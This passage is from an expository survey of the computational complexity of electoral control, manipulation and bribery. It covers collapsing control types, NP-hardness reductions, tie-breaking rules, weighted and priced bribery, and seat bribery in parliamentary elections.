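Approval voting has more collapses because a candidate's number of approvals does not depend on who else is standing. A sole winner remains the sole winner when others leave, a property an earlier section called Unique-WARP. (Carleton and colleagues renamed it Unique-α because the old name came from a misreading of the 1992 paper.) Splitting the candidates therefore cannot make a sole winner lose or tie, and if p is not the sole winner, the chair does not need to act. The two ties-promote types from the Alice example therefore join the four ties-eliminate types in one class. Its six identical types make 15 pairs, nine more than before.

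Of the other five collapses for approval, four are constructive. In these, partition and run-off partition are the same problem, with one collapse for each combination of tie-handling rule and winner model. Together with the destructive collapses, they show that byes never affect whether control by partition is possible under approval voting. Veto also has the fifth collapse.

### Seven more voting rules

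*Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) extends the comparison to seven more rules, adding 64 collapses and 1,901 separations. The table covers all ten rules, and its last column gives the number of distinct problems among the 44 types.

| Rule | How it chooses winners | Collapsing pairs | Different problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | 7 | 40 |
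| Bucklin | Counts first places, then first and second places, and so on until somebody has a majority | 7 | 40 |
| Fallback | Works like Bucklin, but voters rank only candidates they approve of; if nobody gets a majority, most approvals wins | 7 | 40 |
| Normalised range voting | Voters give scores from 0 to k, for some k of at least 2; the count stretches each ballot to the full range and adds up the scores | 7 | 40 |
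| Veto | Fewest last places | 8 | 39 |
| Copeland | Most head-to-head wins, with half a point for a tie | 16 known | At most 38 |
| Llull | The same, with a full point for a tie | 16 known | At most 38 |
| Schulze | Compares chains of head-to-head victories, each chain being as strong as its weakest link | 16 known | At most 38 |
| Approval | Most approvals | 21 | 33 |
| Ranked Pairs | Accepts head-to-head victories from the largest margin down, skipping any that would create a cycle | 62 | 15 |

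Ranked Pairs accounts for 55 of the new collapses. The version in the study breaks ties between equal margins by a fixed order, so it never elects more than one candidate, and neither the tie-handling rule nor the winner model makes a difference. That leaves 16 problems, from eight actions with two goals each. Of these, the two destructive candidate-partition problems are also the same problem.

The other nine new collapses occur under Schulze voting. The same six destructive types coincide under Schulze, Copeland and Llull as under approval voting, but here they coincide because the attack succeeds exactly when p is not a Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner beats every rival head to head, so it is the sole winner of every contest it enters. If some rival beats p, a first round between the two removes p. If p only ties with a rival, the same first round works under the ties-eliminate rule,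 and under the ties-promote rule the chair can arrange a final in which p is not the sole winner. Once again, the 2009 proof already contained this condition for Copeland and Llull, so the count of 64 leaves out their collapses.

Nine relationships under Copeland, Llull and Schulze are still not fully classified.

### What axioms and computers each contribute

Proving that two control types collapse takes a general argument, because they must agree on every election and there are infinitely many. A separation needs only one election on which they differ, and a computer can search for it. But the search has to be repeated for each voting rule, so the 2026 paper looks for simple properties of rules that settle many pairs at once.

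One of its results is that a constructive type never equals a destructive type under any voting rule, whatever the rule's properties. Suppose an election has one candidate, p, and one voter, and the chair cannot add or delete anything. If the rule elects p, the constructive attack succeeds and the destructive one fails. If the rule elects nobody, the reverse happens. Partition changes nothing, because p has no rivals. Carleton and colleagues had noted something similar for deleting voters, but the new theorem covers every comparable pair with opposite goals, 172 of the 322.

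Separation under every rule is stronger than the kinds of separation described above. Plurality separates 315 pairs, but another rule may not. Carleton and colleagues mention the rule under which everybody always loses. All constructive attacks then fail and all destructive attacks succeed, so any two comparable types with the same goal coincide. Opposite goals are therefore the only difference that separates two types under every rule.

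Other results depend on how a rule behaves:

- **Ties.** For adding and deleting, the two winner models give the same problem exactly when the rule never elects more than one candidate. If some election ends in a tie, a chair with a limit of 0 already has an instance on which the models disagree. This does not carry over to partition, since veto and approval allow ties but have a form of voter partition in which the winner model is irrelevant.
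- **Majorities.** Suppose a rule always elects a candidate whom more than half the voters rank first, and elects nobody else. Then constructive control by deleting candidates and by deleting voters are different problems, and neither contains the other. If two voters both prefer a to b, deleting candidate a makes b win, but deleting one voter does not. If two voters rank a over b over c over d and a third ranks d over a over b over c, deleting the first two voters makes d win. Deleting two rivals does not, because the one who remains still beats d by 2 to 1.

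More than half of the 1,901 separations follow from theorems of this kind. The rest come from computer-generated elections, and a separately written program again checked them.

For normalised range voting, a finite search can cover infinitely many rules, because an election that separates two control types when the maximum score is 2 also separates them for every larger maximum k. If every score on the ballots is 0, 1 or 2, raising the maximum from 2 to k multiplies every candidate's total by k/2, so the winners stay the same.

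### Duplicated proofs and resistance counts

The collapses showed that researchers had often proved an attack easy or NP-hard and then written an unnecessary second proof for an attack that was the same set. Carleton and colleagues compare them to a professor who tests every problem for completeness in NP and then again in "cocoNP", which is the same class. Their list of papers with unnecessary work includes the 2009 paper that contained the conditions.

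The collapses also complicated what Carleton and colleagues call something of a race to find natural voting rules that resist as many control types as possible. Papers counted the types each rule resisted, and a 2016 survey tabulates 22 types in the unique-winner model for twelve rules. Such a list counts plurality's resistance to DC-PC-TE-UW and DC-RPC-TE-UW, for example, as two results, although they are the same problem.

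The universal collapses distort these scores only slightly. Most of the seven pairs involve the co-winner model, so there is only one duplicate among the unique-winner types and two among the co-winner types. Collapses specific to one rule distort them more. Under approval voting, the 22 unique-winner types are only 17 different problems.

Carleton and colleagues see arguments for and against counting identical types separately. Doing so gives extra weight to one problem. But the chair's actions are different, and a rule that resists four of them blocks four lines of attack. Merging the duplicates would also leave different rules with scores out of different totals. Carleton and colleagues object mainly to the count itself, because it treats all control types as equally important. Somebody choosing a voting rule should ask whether it resists the attacks likely in that setting. This seems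 right, and it would apply even if no two types had collapsed. For example, an organisation whose chair controls the voter list but not the nominations gains little from a rule that resists ten kinds of candidate control.

### Turning one successful attack into another

As Carleton and colleagues note in the short version of *Search versus Search*, a collapse does not by itself show that successful attacks of the two types are equally hard to find. If P differs from NP ∩ coNP, identical decision problems can have very different search problems.

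A split that works for one type may fail for the other. In the nine-voter election under plurality, the chair can put c in one part and a and b in the other. This split stops a from winning in a run-off partition but, as described earlier, not if a and b have a bye.

The proof of the collapse shows how to repair the split. Since a lost its contest with b, the chair makes that contest the first round and gives c the bye. In general, the chair puts all the candidates from the contest in which p failed into the part that holds a first round. Swapping the two parts is not always enough, because p may have lost only in the final.

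The chair has to work out who won each contest to find the one that p lost. In *Search versus Search*, Carleton and colleagues therefore assume access to the winner problem, an assumption that is unnecessary for rules whose winners are easy to compute. They show that, with this access, a solution for one control type can be turned into a solution for the other in polynomial time. This holds for all seven universal collapses and for the extra collapses of veto and approval.

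Under any rule with the Unique-α property, destructive control by partition of candidates in the unique-winner model is the same problem whether candidates who tie for first in the first round all advance or are all eliminated. If any partition succeeds under one way of handling ties, giving every candidate a bye to the final round succeeds under both, so the chair can choose that partition without knowing who would win.

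For the universal collapses, part of this result also follows indirectly. Search reduces to decision for these destructive types, so a chair who can solve one type can also find attacks of the other. The translation is more direct because it starts from one successful split and needs only a few winner computations.

### How hard these searches are

Knowing that two searches are equally hard leaves open whether both are easy. Carleton and colleagues settled this for every collapse under plurality, veto and approval:

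| Rule | Identical control types | Finding a successful split |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Destructive partition and run-off partition of candidates, in both universal classes | NP-hard |
| Veto | Destructive partition and run-off partition of candidates, in both universal classes | NP-hard |
| Veto | Destructive partition of voters with ties eliminating, in both winner models | Easy |
| Approval | All collapsing types | Easy |

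In the NP-hard cases, a polynomial-time algorithm with a SAT oracle could find a split, so these searches are no harder than the standard NP-complete problems.

Most of the NP-hardness results follow from older proofs about the decision versions. For plurality with ties promoting, earlier work covered only the unique-winner model, but Carleton and colleagues proved the remaining case by adapting a proof from *Anyone but Him*. The proof uses the hitting set problem, which is NP-complete. In this problem, one is given n sets whose members come from a list of m elements, and must decide whether it is possible to choose at most k elements so that every set contains at least one of them.

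The election has a target c, a rival w and one candidate for each element. The voters are as follows:

| Number of voters | Top of the ranking |
|---|---|
| 2(m − k) + 2n(k + 1) + 4 | c, then w |
| 2n(k + 1) + 5 | w, then c |
| 2(k + 1) for each set | The elements of that set, then c |
| 2 for each element | That element, then w |

By the condition for this collapse, the chair can stop c exactly when c has a losing set. Suppose c and w stand together with j of the element candidates, and that these j elements miss ℓ of the sets. Each missed set sends its 2(k + 1) voters to c, and each absent element sends its two voters to w. The lead of w over c is then

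1 + 2(k − j) − 2(k + 1)ℓ.

The lead is negative if any set is missed. Otherwise, it is positive exactly when j is at most k. No element candidate can overtake c, and c always wins without w in the contest. So c has a losing set exactly when k or fewer elements are enough to hit every set, and a fast way to tell whether the chair can stop c would also solve the hitting set problem. Because of the collapse, the same proof covers both partition and run-off partition.

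## How the attacker's goal and the treatment of ties change the result

Stopping a candidate is often much easier than making one win, most clearly in voter control under Condorcet's rule. A Condorcet winner must beat every rival head to head, so an attacker can stop a candidate by getting just one rival to tie with them.

### Deleting voters under Condorcet's rule

Suppose the chair wants to stop b in the nine-voter election, where b beats a by 5 to 4 and c by 7 to 2. Deleting one voter who prefers b to a makes that contest 4–4, so b is no longer the Condorcet winner. Tying b with c instead would take five deletions. Each deletion shrinks the target's lead over a rival by at most one, so the chair only has to check whether the smallest lead is at most the limit k. This is the algorithm in *Anyone but Him*, by Hemaspaandra and colleagues. To add voters instead, the chair looks for a rival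 with enough support in the pool to cancel the target's lead.

A chair who wants p to win has to overtake every rival with the same k deletions, and a deletion that helps against one rival may hurt against another. Faliszewski and colleagues used this conflict in the proof that replaced the faulty one of 1992. They start from exact cover, an NP-complete problem. Its input is a set of 3k elements and a list of n triples of them, and the question is whether some k of the triples contain every element exactly once. The election has the candidate p, a rival r and one candidate for each element:

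| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| n − 1 | All elements, then p, then r |
| n − k + 2 | p, then r, then all elements |
| 1 for each triple | r, then the other elements, then p, then the triple |
| 1 for each triple | r, then the triple, then p, then the other elements |

Here r leads p by k − 1 votes, and each element leads p by k − 3. p can beat r only if the chair uses all k deletions on voters who prefer r to p. p then beats an element by one vote if exactly one deleted voter ranked p above it, but loses by one vote if two did. So at most one deleted voter may rank p above any given element. When k is at least 3, the chair can achieve this only by deleting k voters from the third row whose triples do not overlap, and these triples together contain all 3k elements. A fast algorithm for deciding whether p can win would therefore also solve exact cover quickly.

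In the same election, r is the Condorcet winner. Stopping r is trivial because the chair can delete k − 1 voters who prefer r to p, which leaves the two tied.

For partition of voters, the chair needs two rivals, one in each part to keep the target from winning it. In the nine-voter election, the chair can stop b by putting the four a-voters and the three b-voters in one part, where a beats b by 4 to 3, and the two c-voters in the other. Then b doesn't reach the final. The chair can try every pair of rivals, so this problem is easy too.

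Trying rivals one at a time also works for many other rules, provided that the rule always elects somebody and the attack does not change the list of candidates. In that case, p fails to be the sole winner exactly when some rival wins or ties for first place. An attacker with a fast constructive algorithm for the co-winner model can run it once for each rival. Such attacks are therefore essentially no harder in their destructive form in the unique-winner model than in their constructive form in the co-winner model.

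### Plurality, Condorcet and approval compared

The table gives the results from the 1992 paper and *Anyone but Him* for three rules, in the unique-winner model with no limit on added candidates. Each cell gives the constructive result first, then the destructive one.

| Control action | Plurality | Condorcet | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding candidates | Resistant / resistant | Immune / vulnerable | Immune / vulnerable |
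| Deleting candidates | Resistant / resistant | Vulnerable / immune | Vulnerable / immune |
| Both partitions of candidates, ties eliminate | Resistant / resistant | Vulnerable / immune | Vulnerable / immune |
| Both partitions of candidates, ties promote | Resistant / resistant | Vulnerable / immune | Immune / immune |
| Adding voters | Vulnerable / vulnerable | Resistant / vulnerable | Resistant / vulnerable |
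| Deleting voters | Vulnerable / vulnerable | Resistant / vulnerable | Resistant / vulnerable |
| Partition of voters, ties eliminate | Vulnerable / vulnerable | Resistant / vulnerable | Resistant / vulnerable |
| Partition of voters, ties promote | Resistant / resistant | Resistant / vulnerable | Resistant / vulnerable |

None of the destructive problems is hard under Condorcet's rule or approval voting. Some of the immunity results come in pairs, because adding candidates reverses deleting them. If deleting some candidates stops p from being the sole winner, adding them back makes p the sole winner again. A rule is therefore immune to destructive control by deleting candidates exactly when it is immune to constructive control by adding them.

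Under plurality, candidate control is hard for both goals. Picking one rival is not enough, because a rival's score depends on who else is standing. In the hitting set election from the previous section, w overtakes c only if the right element candidates are there to take votes from c. Hemaspaandra and colleagues used this construction to prove every destructive "resistant" entry in the plurality column. For adding candidates, they start with c and w and put the element candidates in the pool. For deleting candidates, they start with everyone standing and let the chair remove m − k of them.

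### Ties in the first round

For partition of voters under plurality, the tie-handling rule determines whether the problem is easy. If ties eliminate, each part sends at most one candidate to the final, so the chair has few possible finals to consider. If ties promote, any group of candidates can tie and advance together, and choosing a useful group is again as hard as the hitting set problem.

Eliminating tied candidates also gives the chair another way to stop a candidate from winning. To stop candidate a in the nine-voter election, the chair can put three a-voters in one part with the three b-voters, and the tie eliminates both candidates. In the other part, c beats a by two votes to one, so c is alone in the final. The same method works whenever the target has no more first places than the two strongest rivals combined.

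When the chair partitions the candidates to make someone win, approval voting is vulnerable if ties eliminate and immune if ties promote. Suppose one voter approves of a, b and c, and another approves only of a and b. If ties eliminate, the chair can give c a bye and put a and b in the first round, where they tie and are both eliminated, so c wins. If ties promote, a and b both reach the final and c loses.

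Small differences in how ties count can also lead to mistakes in proofs. In March 2026, Hemaspaandra and colleagues corrected an algorithm from their 2007 journal article, for destructive control of approval voting by partition of voters with ties promoting. To remove a target c in the first round under this rule, a rival must strictly beat c in each part. The old algorithm gave up on a pair of rivals if no voter approved of just one of them and neither of the other two candidates. Their counterexample has seven voters:

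| Number of voters | Approve of |
|---|---|
| 2 | a and c |
| 3 | b and c |
| 1 | a |
| 1 | a and b |

Nobody approves only of b, so the old algorithm classified c as safe. But if the first and third rows form one part, a beats c by 3 to 2 in that part, and b beats c by 4 to 3 in the other. The corrected algorithm is still fast, so the entry in the table is still correct.

### The value of a tied contest

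Under Copeland's rule, ties in head-to-head contests also affect the candidates' scores. Variants of the rule differ in α, the number of points each candidate gets for a tie, which is usually 1/2 but is 1 in Llull's version. A football league that gives three points for a win and one for a draw in effect uses α = 1/3.

A single manipulator can use the greedy algorithm for any α. But Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2008), in *Copeland Voting*, proved that manipulation by two voters is NP-complete for every rational α strictly between 0 and 1 except 1/2. Copeland was the first rule known to be easy for one manipulator to exploit but hard for a coalition of fixed size. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2010) extended the NP-completeness result to α = 0 and α = 1, which they considered, along with 1/2, the truly interesting cases.

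The usual value, α = 1/2, was still the only unsettled case when *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* (2016) listed the known results, and it appears to remain open. It differs from the other values partly because every contest is then worth one point in total, whether it ends in a win or a tie, while with any other α, turning a win into a tie changes the total number of points in the election.

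In control problems, the value of α usually changes the proof but not the complexity. For example, Faliszewski and colleagues showed that constructive control by partition of candidates with ties eliminating is hard both for Llull's rule and for smaller values of α, but they needed quite different proofs for the two cases. The main exception, described earlier, is constructive control by adding candidates without a limit.

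Copeland's rule resists voter control and bribery for both goals, because a candidate can lose a contest and still have the highest score. In one of the bribery proofs, the leader u beats everybody, and k bribes can overturn only one of its wins, the one against p. That takes one point from u, which still wins or ties for first unless another candidate beats every rival, and only p could do that. Stopping u therefore means making p the sole winner, and deciding whether this is possible solves exact cover. Under Condorcet's rule, overturning the one contest would be enough to stop u.

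### Ties for first place

In *Ties Matter*, Obraztsova, Elkind and Hazon showed that the rules Bartholdi and colleagues had found easy to manipulate remain easy when a fixed order of candidates breaks ties, rather than ties always going to the manipulator's preferred candidate p. The greedy algorithm needs only one change: it can let another candidate tie with p only if p comes before that candidate in the order.

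When ties are broken at random, p may win only with some probability, so the manipulator instead gives each candidate a value and tries to maximise the average value of the tied winners. Suppose one of the two c-voters in the nine-voter election values c at 10, b at 6 and a at 0. If she votes sincerely under plurality, a wins and she gets 0. If she votes for b, a and b tie 4–4 and she gets 3 on average.

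*Ties Matter* shows that all scoring rules remain easy to manipulate when ties are broken at random. Suppose the manipulator wants the top-scoring candidates to have an average value to them of at least q. An algorithm can test whether this is possible by trying each possible winning score T. For each T, it assigns candidates to places on the ballot so that nobody exceeds T and at least one candidate reaches it. Each candidate who reaches T adds their value minus q to a total, and the average is at least q exactly when this total is not negative. Finding the assignment with the highest total is a standard easy problem.

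Other rules do become hard:

| Rule | Fixed order | Random choice among the tied | Worst tie-breaking rule that a computer can apply quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Maximin | Easy | Easy if the manipulator values only p; hard in general | Hard |
| Copeland | Easy | Hard | Hard |

A tie-breaking rule can itself make manipulation computationally hard. Suppose that each voter approves of exactly half the candidates and that all candidates are level before the manipulator votes. The tied winners are then the candidates on the manipulator's ballot. Let the candidates be p, one spare candidate, and two for each variable in a formula, one for "true" and one for "false". The candidates' names encode the formula. The tie-breaking rule elects p if the other tied candidates form a satisfying assignment, and another tied candidate otherwise. A computer can apply this rule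 quickly, but deciding whether the manipulator can make p win means solving SAT. This construction does not work for plurality, because a plurality ballot adds a point to only one candidate and the manipulator can try them all.

Control by tie-breaking, which the standard list of control types omits, is trivial if the only tie is for first place. But in STV, a tie for last place can occur in any round. Suppose a tenth voter, who ranks c over b over a, joins the nine, so that a has 4 first places and b and c have 3 each. If the organiser eliminates c, b beats a by 6 to 4, and if the organiser eliminates b, c beats a by the same margin. With many candidates, each decision affects which ties come later, and deciding whether some series of choices elects p is NP-complete. The 2013 paper on this form of control found that the problem can be hard even for a rule with two stages. Control by tie-breaking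 is also NP-complete for Ranked Pairs if the organiser may choose the order in which to consider equal margins.

### Which winner model should be the default?

The main argument for the co-winner model is that it builds no tie-breaking decision into the definition. The advantage of the unique-winner model is that an attack that makes p the sole winner works however the organiser breaks ties. In their 2006 survey, Faliszewski and colleagues call the traditional choices of model "largely a matter of taste" but follow them so that papers on the same topic remain comparable.

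The co-winner and unique-winner models usually give the same complexity. The survey cites this result for the winner problems of three complicated rules, though proving it took some work. Faliszewski and colleagues proved their control and bribery results for Copeland's rule in both models. But agreement is not guaranteed. According to *Complexity of Manipulative Actions When Voting with Ties* (2015), manipulating Copeland's rule with three candidates and weighted voters is NP-complete for every α below 1 in the co-winner model, but only for α = 0 in the unique-winner model. For Schulze's rule, *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule* (2013) gives a fast algorithm for unweighted manipulators in both models, but for weighted manipulators only in the co-winner model.

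The co-winner model seems the better default because it does not implicitly treat a tie as a defeat. Comparability is a good reason to prove results in both models, but not to prefer the less natural one. Even results in both models may not cover a real election. Under Borda, for example, manipulation by one voter is easy if ties always go to p or always go against p, but it can be hard under other tie-breaking rules.

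### Seats in parliament

In a parliamentary election, an attacker may care about the number of seats a party gets. Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues (2026), in *How to Tamper with a Parliament*, define the following form of bribery:

*Given:* the parties and votes, the number of seats, a threshold, a party P, a target ℓ and a budget k.

*Question:* can P get at least ℓ seats if the attacker changes at most k votes?

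The threshold is the number of votes a party needs to get any seats. In the destructive version, the attacker wants a given party P to get at most ℓ seats. The attacker may instead want P to win more seats than any other party, or to prevent P from doing so.

One of their examples has five parties with 1,104, 363, 355, 178 and 52 votes, six seats and a threshold of 100 votes. Under the D'Hondt method, each party's total is divided by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the seats go to the highest results. The largest party gets four seats and the next two get one each. The largest party wins the last seat with 1,104 / 4 = 276. If the attacker moves 79 votes from the largest party to the fourth, the fourth has 257 votes and takes this seat, because 1,025 / 4 is 256.25. Moving 78 votes would not be enough.

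Bredereck and colleagues studied D'Hondt and related methods, the largest-remainder method, and first-past-the-post, in which the leading party takes all of a district's seats. The complexity depends on the goal and the number of districts:

| Goal | One district | Several districts |
|---|---|---|
| P gets at least, or at most, ℓ seats | Easy | Easy |
| P has more seats than any other party | Easy | NP-hard |
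| P does not have the most seats | Easy | Easy under first-past-the-post, otherwise NP-hard |

If only P's seats matter, the attacker can calculate the cost of each possible gain in each district and choose the cheapest combination. If P must finish ahead of every other party, the attacker must also track where each rival gains and loses seats.

In experiments on real election data, simple strategies often had to change 1.2 to 3 times as many votes as the attacks found by the optimal algorithms, and sometimes more than 6.5 times as many. Attacks required especially few changes when a rival party was just above the threshold. In some of these cases, changing 0.25 percent of the votes gained party P 4.4 or even 12.5 percent of all seats.

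Thresholds also waste votes. In France, more than 19 percent of the votes in the 2019 European election went to parties below the threshold. Bredereck and colleagues propose giving these voters a second chance by counting each vote for the voter's favourite among the remaining parties. Under this rule, the attacks are NP-hard even with one district.

### Coalitions

*Coalition Tactics* (Barr, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) studies bribery and control by an attacker who supports a fixed coalition instead of a single party. It uses vote shares in place of seats and counts only votes for parties above the threshold. The attacker wants the coalition to reach a target share of these votes, and may also want a favoured party to have a target share of the coalition's votes.

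In one example, 75 voters choose among the coalition parties p, c₁ and c₂ and the opposition parties o₁ and o₂. The threshold is 15 percent, and both targets are 50 percent. The chair may remove one party, whose voters then turn to their second choice.

| Party removed | Votes for p, c₁, c₂, o₁, o₂ | Coalition's share | p's share of the coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20, 10, 0, 25, 20 | 31% | 100% |
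| o₁ | 25, 30, 0, –, 20 | 73% | 45% |
| o₂ | 20, 10, 20, 25, – | 62% | 50% |

Removing o₁, the largest opposition party, helps the coalition most but makes c₁ stronger than p. Only removing o₂ meets both targets.

Barr and colleagues found that bribery is easy for both goals and any threshold if each voter has a fixed price. If the briber instead pays for each pair of parties whose order changes on a ballot, bribery is easy without a threshold but NP-hard with one. Adding and deleting voters is easy. Adding and deleting parties is either useless to the attacker or hard, depending on the variant. In the hard variants, probably no algorithm stays efficient on large elections, even when the chair may add or delete only a few parties.

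## Weights, prices and divisible electorates

In the attacks described so far, most voters have had a weight of 1 and the same price. Real electorates are often less uniform. Shareholders vote in proportion to their shares, and American states have different numbers of votes in the Electoral College. A voter of weight 3 adds as much to a candidate's score as three voters of weight 1, but Faliszewski and colleagues stress in their 2006 survey that the two cases are quite different. An attacker can bribe just one of the three voters of weight 1, but cannot bribe only part of the voter of weight 3.

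### Plurality bribery with weights and prices

Bribery under plurality is computationally easy when all voters have the same weight and price. The briber repeatedly pays someone who votes for a current winner to vote for the preferred candidate, p, instead, until p wins or the briber reaches the limit on bribes.

When voters have weights, the choice of whom to bribe is no longer clear. Suppose candidate a has two voters of weight 3, b has voters of weights 2, 2, 2 and 1, and p has none. The briber can bribe at most two voters.

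| Bribed voters | a | b | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Both voters of weight 3 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| One of weight 3 and one of weight 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Bribing the two heaviest voters fails because it takes nothing away from b. In other elections, bribing the heaviest voters is the best plan.

Faliszewski and colleagues found a fast algorithm for this problem. Suppose the briber knew p's final score, r. The briber would buy the heaviest voters of every rival above r until none was above it, then buy the heaviest remaining voters until p had r. The briber does not know r, but only needs to try the scores that some rival would have after losing its heaviest voter, its two heaviest, and so on. In the example, b has 5 after losing its heaviest voter, and r = 5 gives the successful attack. If voters have different prices but equal weights, the same method works with the cheapest voters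 in place of the heaviest, and the briber can try every r up to the number of voters.

When voters have both weights and prices, the bribery problem is NP-complete, even with only two candidates. The proof starts from Partition, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers with an even total can be divided into two parts with equal sums.

Take the list 3, 1, 4, 2, 2, which adds up to 12. The corresponding election has five voters, who all prefer c to p:

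| Voter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Price | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The budget is 6, half the total. In the co-winner model, p needs a weight of at least 6 to tie with c. Each unit of weight costs one unit of money, so the briber can buy at most 6. The bribery can therefore succeed if and only if some group of voters costs exactly 6, which means that the list can be split into two parts with equal sums. Voters 3 and 4 together cost 6. A briber who starts by buying voters 3 and 2 has 1 left, which is not enough to buy anyone else, and p loses by 7 to 5.

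The same construction works for any list, so a fast algorithm for this kind of bribery would also solve Partition. Adding one voter of weight 1 who already supports p adapts the construction to the unique-winner model.

Weights alone make the problem hard if the briber may not ask anybody to vote for p. Faliszewski and colleagues call this negative bribery, and a briber might prefer it for fear that purchased votes for p would attract attention. Suppose p has one supporter of weight 6, the five voters above all support c, and a third candidate, d, has no supporters. Even with unlimited bribes, p can win only if the briber moves a weight of exactly 6 from c to d, and finding such a group of voters is Partition again. With prices but no weights, negative bribery is easy. The briber moves the cheapest voters away from each rival who is ahead of p and can give any of these votes to any rival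 who is behind.

### How the input writes its numbers

Partition is hard only when the numbers are large. Writing a million takes 20 digits in binary but a million strokes in unary, which uses one stroke per unit. An algorithm that takes a million steps may therefore be slow relative to the length of the binary input but fast relative to the length of the unary input.

To solve the example, the briber can go through the voters one by one and record every amount up to 6 that some group of them costs:

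| Voters considered | Possible costs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 0, 1, 3, 4 |
| 1 to 3 | 0, 1, 3, 4, 5 |
| 1 to 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |

Each row adds the new voter's price to each of the previous costs. A row has at most one entry for each amount up to the budget. If the budget is a hundred-digit number, the rows could become too long to compute. When the numbers are written in unary, the input is already about as long as a row, so the algorithm takes polynomial time.

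It is enough for either the weights or the prices to be in unary. If the prices are in unary, the table records the greatest weight that each sum of money can buy. If the weights are in unary, it records the lowest price of each amount of weight.

With more than two candidates, a briber who first brings the rivals down as cheaply as possible and then buys votes for p can spend more than necessary. Suppose a rival c has two voters, one with weight and price 10 and the other with weight and price 7. The cheapest way to bring c down to 10 is to bribe the voter who costs 7, but p then has only 7 and needs the other voter too. Bribing only the voter who costs 10 would have been enough. The algorithm of Faliszewski and colleagues therefore tries every rival as the strongest one after the attack, and every amount of money spent on that rival's voters. This fixes the score that p must reach and the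 other rivals must not exceed.

Plurality bribery is hard only if both weights and prices can be very large. Faliszewski and colleagues observe that voters set their own prices and may often set them fairly low. Approval bribery is hard even without weights or prices, because the difficulty comes from overlaps between ballots.

### Manipulation with three or four candidates

When there are few candidates, a single manipulator can try every ballot. A larger coalition whose members have equal weight can try every combination of ballots that might affect the result differently. With three candidates, ten manipulators can fill in their ballots in 6¹⁰ ways, or about 60 million, but the winner depends only on how many of them cast each ranking, so there are only 3,003 cases to check. In general, n manipulators and m candidates give at most (n + 1)^(m!) cases, which is polynomial in n when m is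 fixed. Manipulation by unweighted voters is therefore easy with any fixed number of candidates, provided that the winner is easy to compute.

If the manipulators have different weights, it matters who casts which ballot. Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang's *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?* (2007) works out how many candidates it takes to make weighted manipulation NP-complete. Besides familiar rules, it covers cups, which are knockout tournaments of head-to-head contests, and plurality with run-off, in which the top two candidates go on to a final.

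| Rule | Making p win | Stopping p |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Easy | Easy |
| Cup with a known draw | Easy | Easy |
| Borda, veto | Hard from 3 candidates | Easy |
| STV, plurality with run-off | Hard from 3 candidates | Hard from 3 candidates |
| Copeland, maximin | Hard from 4 candidates | Easy |
| Cup with a random draw after the vote | Hard from 7 candidates | Easy with 2 candidates, open from 3 |

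The entry for Copeland applies to the unique-winner model. In the co-winner model, as mentioned earlier, three candidates are enough.

The veto rule illustrates how weights make manipulation hard. Suppose a sincere voter of weight 6 vetoes p, and five manipulators have weights 3, 1, 4, 2 and 2. For p to win, a and b must each receive vetoes with a total weight of at least 6. The manipulators have a total weight of 12, so they must split it equally between a and b. Deciding whether such a split exists is the Partition problem again. Under plurality, they would all vote for p, so they would not need to split their weight.

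Stopping p is easy under veto and Borda because the coalition can again try one rival at a time, with every member ranking that rival first and p last. Under STV, this may not be enough. If p would beat either of two rivals head to head, the coalition has to get p eliminated in the first round by dividing its weight so that both rivals stay ahead of p. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates* (2002), an early version of this work, had already identified STV as the exception to the general rule that destructive manipulation is easier.

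### A complete classification for scoring rules

In 2007, Edith and Lane Hemaspaandra determined the complexity of weighted manipulation for every scoring rule with a fixed number of candidates. Let α₁ be the points for first place, α₂ for second place, and so on down to αₘ for last place. Weighted manipulation is easy if α₂ = α₃ = … = αₘ and NP-complete otherwise. A result that classifies every case as either easy or NP-complete is called a dichotomy.

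The easy scoring rules treat all places below the first alike. They are plurality, rules equivalent to it, and the trivial rule under which all candidates always tie. Under any other scoring rule, the manipulators must decide how to distribute their weight over the lower places. With two candidates there is only one lower place, so the first hard case has three candidates.

Faliszewski and colleagues extended the classification to bribery:

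| Scoring rule, fixed number of candidates | Prices only | Weights only | Weights and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| All places earn the same | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Only first place earns more | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| All others | Easy | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Part of this follows from the result for manipulation, because any manipulation problem becomes a priced bribery problem if bribing each manipulator costs 0, bribing any other voter costs 1, and the budget is 0.

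Without prices, the proof has to use weights to ensure that the briber has no reason to choose anyone outside the coalition. Each coalition member starts with p in last place and weighs at least twice as much as any outsider. Suppose first place earns s points and last place earns none. Bribing an outsider of weight w can improve p's score relative to a rival's by at most 2sw, since p gains at most sw and the rival loses at most sw. Moving p from last to first on a coalition member's ballot raises p's score by at least 2sw and raises no rival's score. The briber can therefore always replace an outsider with a coalition member.

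Prices alone never make these problems hard, because a voter's price stops mattering once the briber has paid it, and all bribed voters are then interchangeable. The cheapest voters with a given ranking are always the best to buy, so the briber can simply enumerate how many voters to buy from each ranking and how many to assign to each new one. But a voter's weight still affects the result after the bribe. If the weights are written in unary, all the problems in the table become easy.

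The enumeration is slow even with few candidates, because the exponent grows with m!. Faliszewski and colleagues showed that, unless P equals NP, no algorithm for all scoring rules can run in time polynomial in both the number of voters and the number of candidates. Such an algorithm would solve, in polynomial time, the NP-complete problem behind their hardness proof for approval bribery.

### Paying for each change in a ranking

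In these models, a bribed voter charges the same for exchanging two minor candidates as for reversing the whole ballot. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2009), in *Swap Bribery*, instead set a price for each exchange of two neighbouring candidates:

The input is an election, a candidate p, a budget, and, for each voter and each pair of candidates, the price of swapping the two when they are next to each other in that voter's ranking.

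*Question:* can the briber make p win with a series of swaps whose total price is within the budget?

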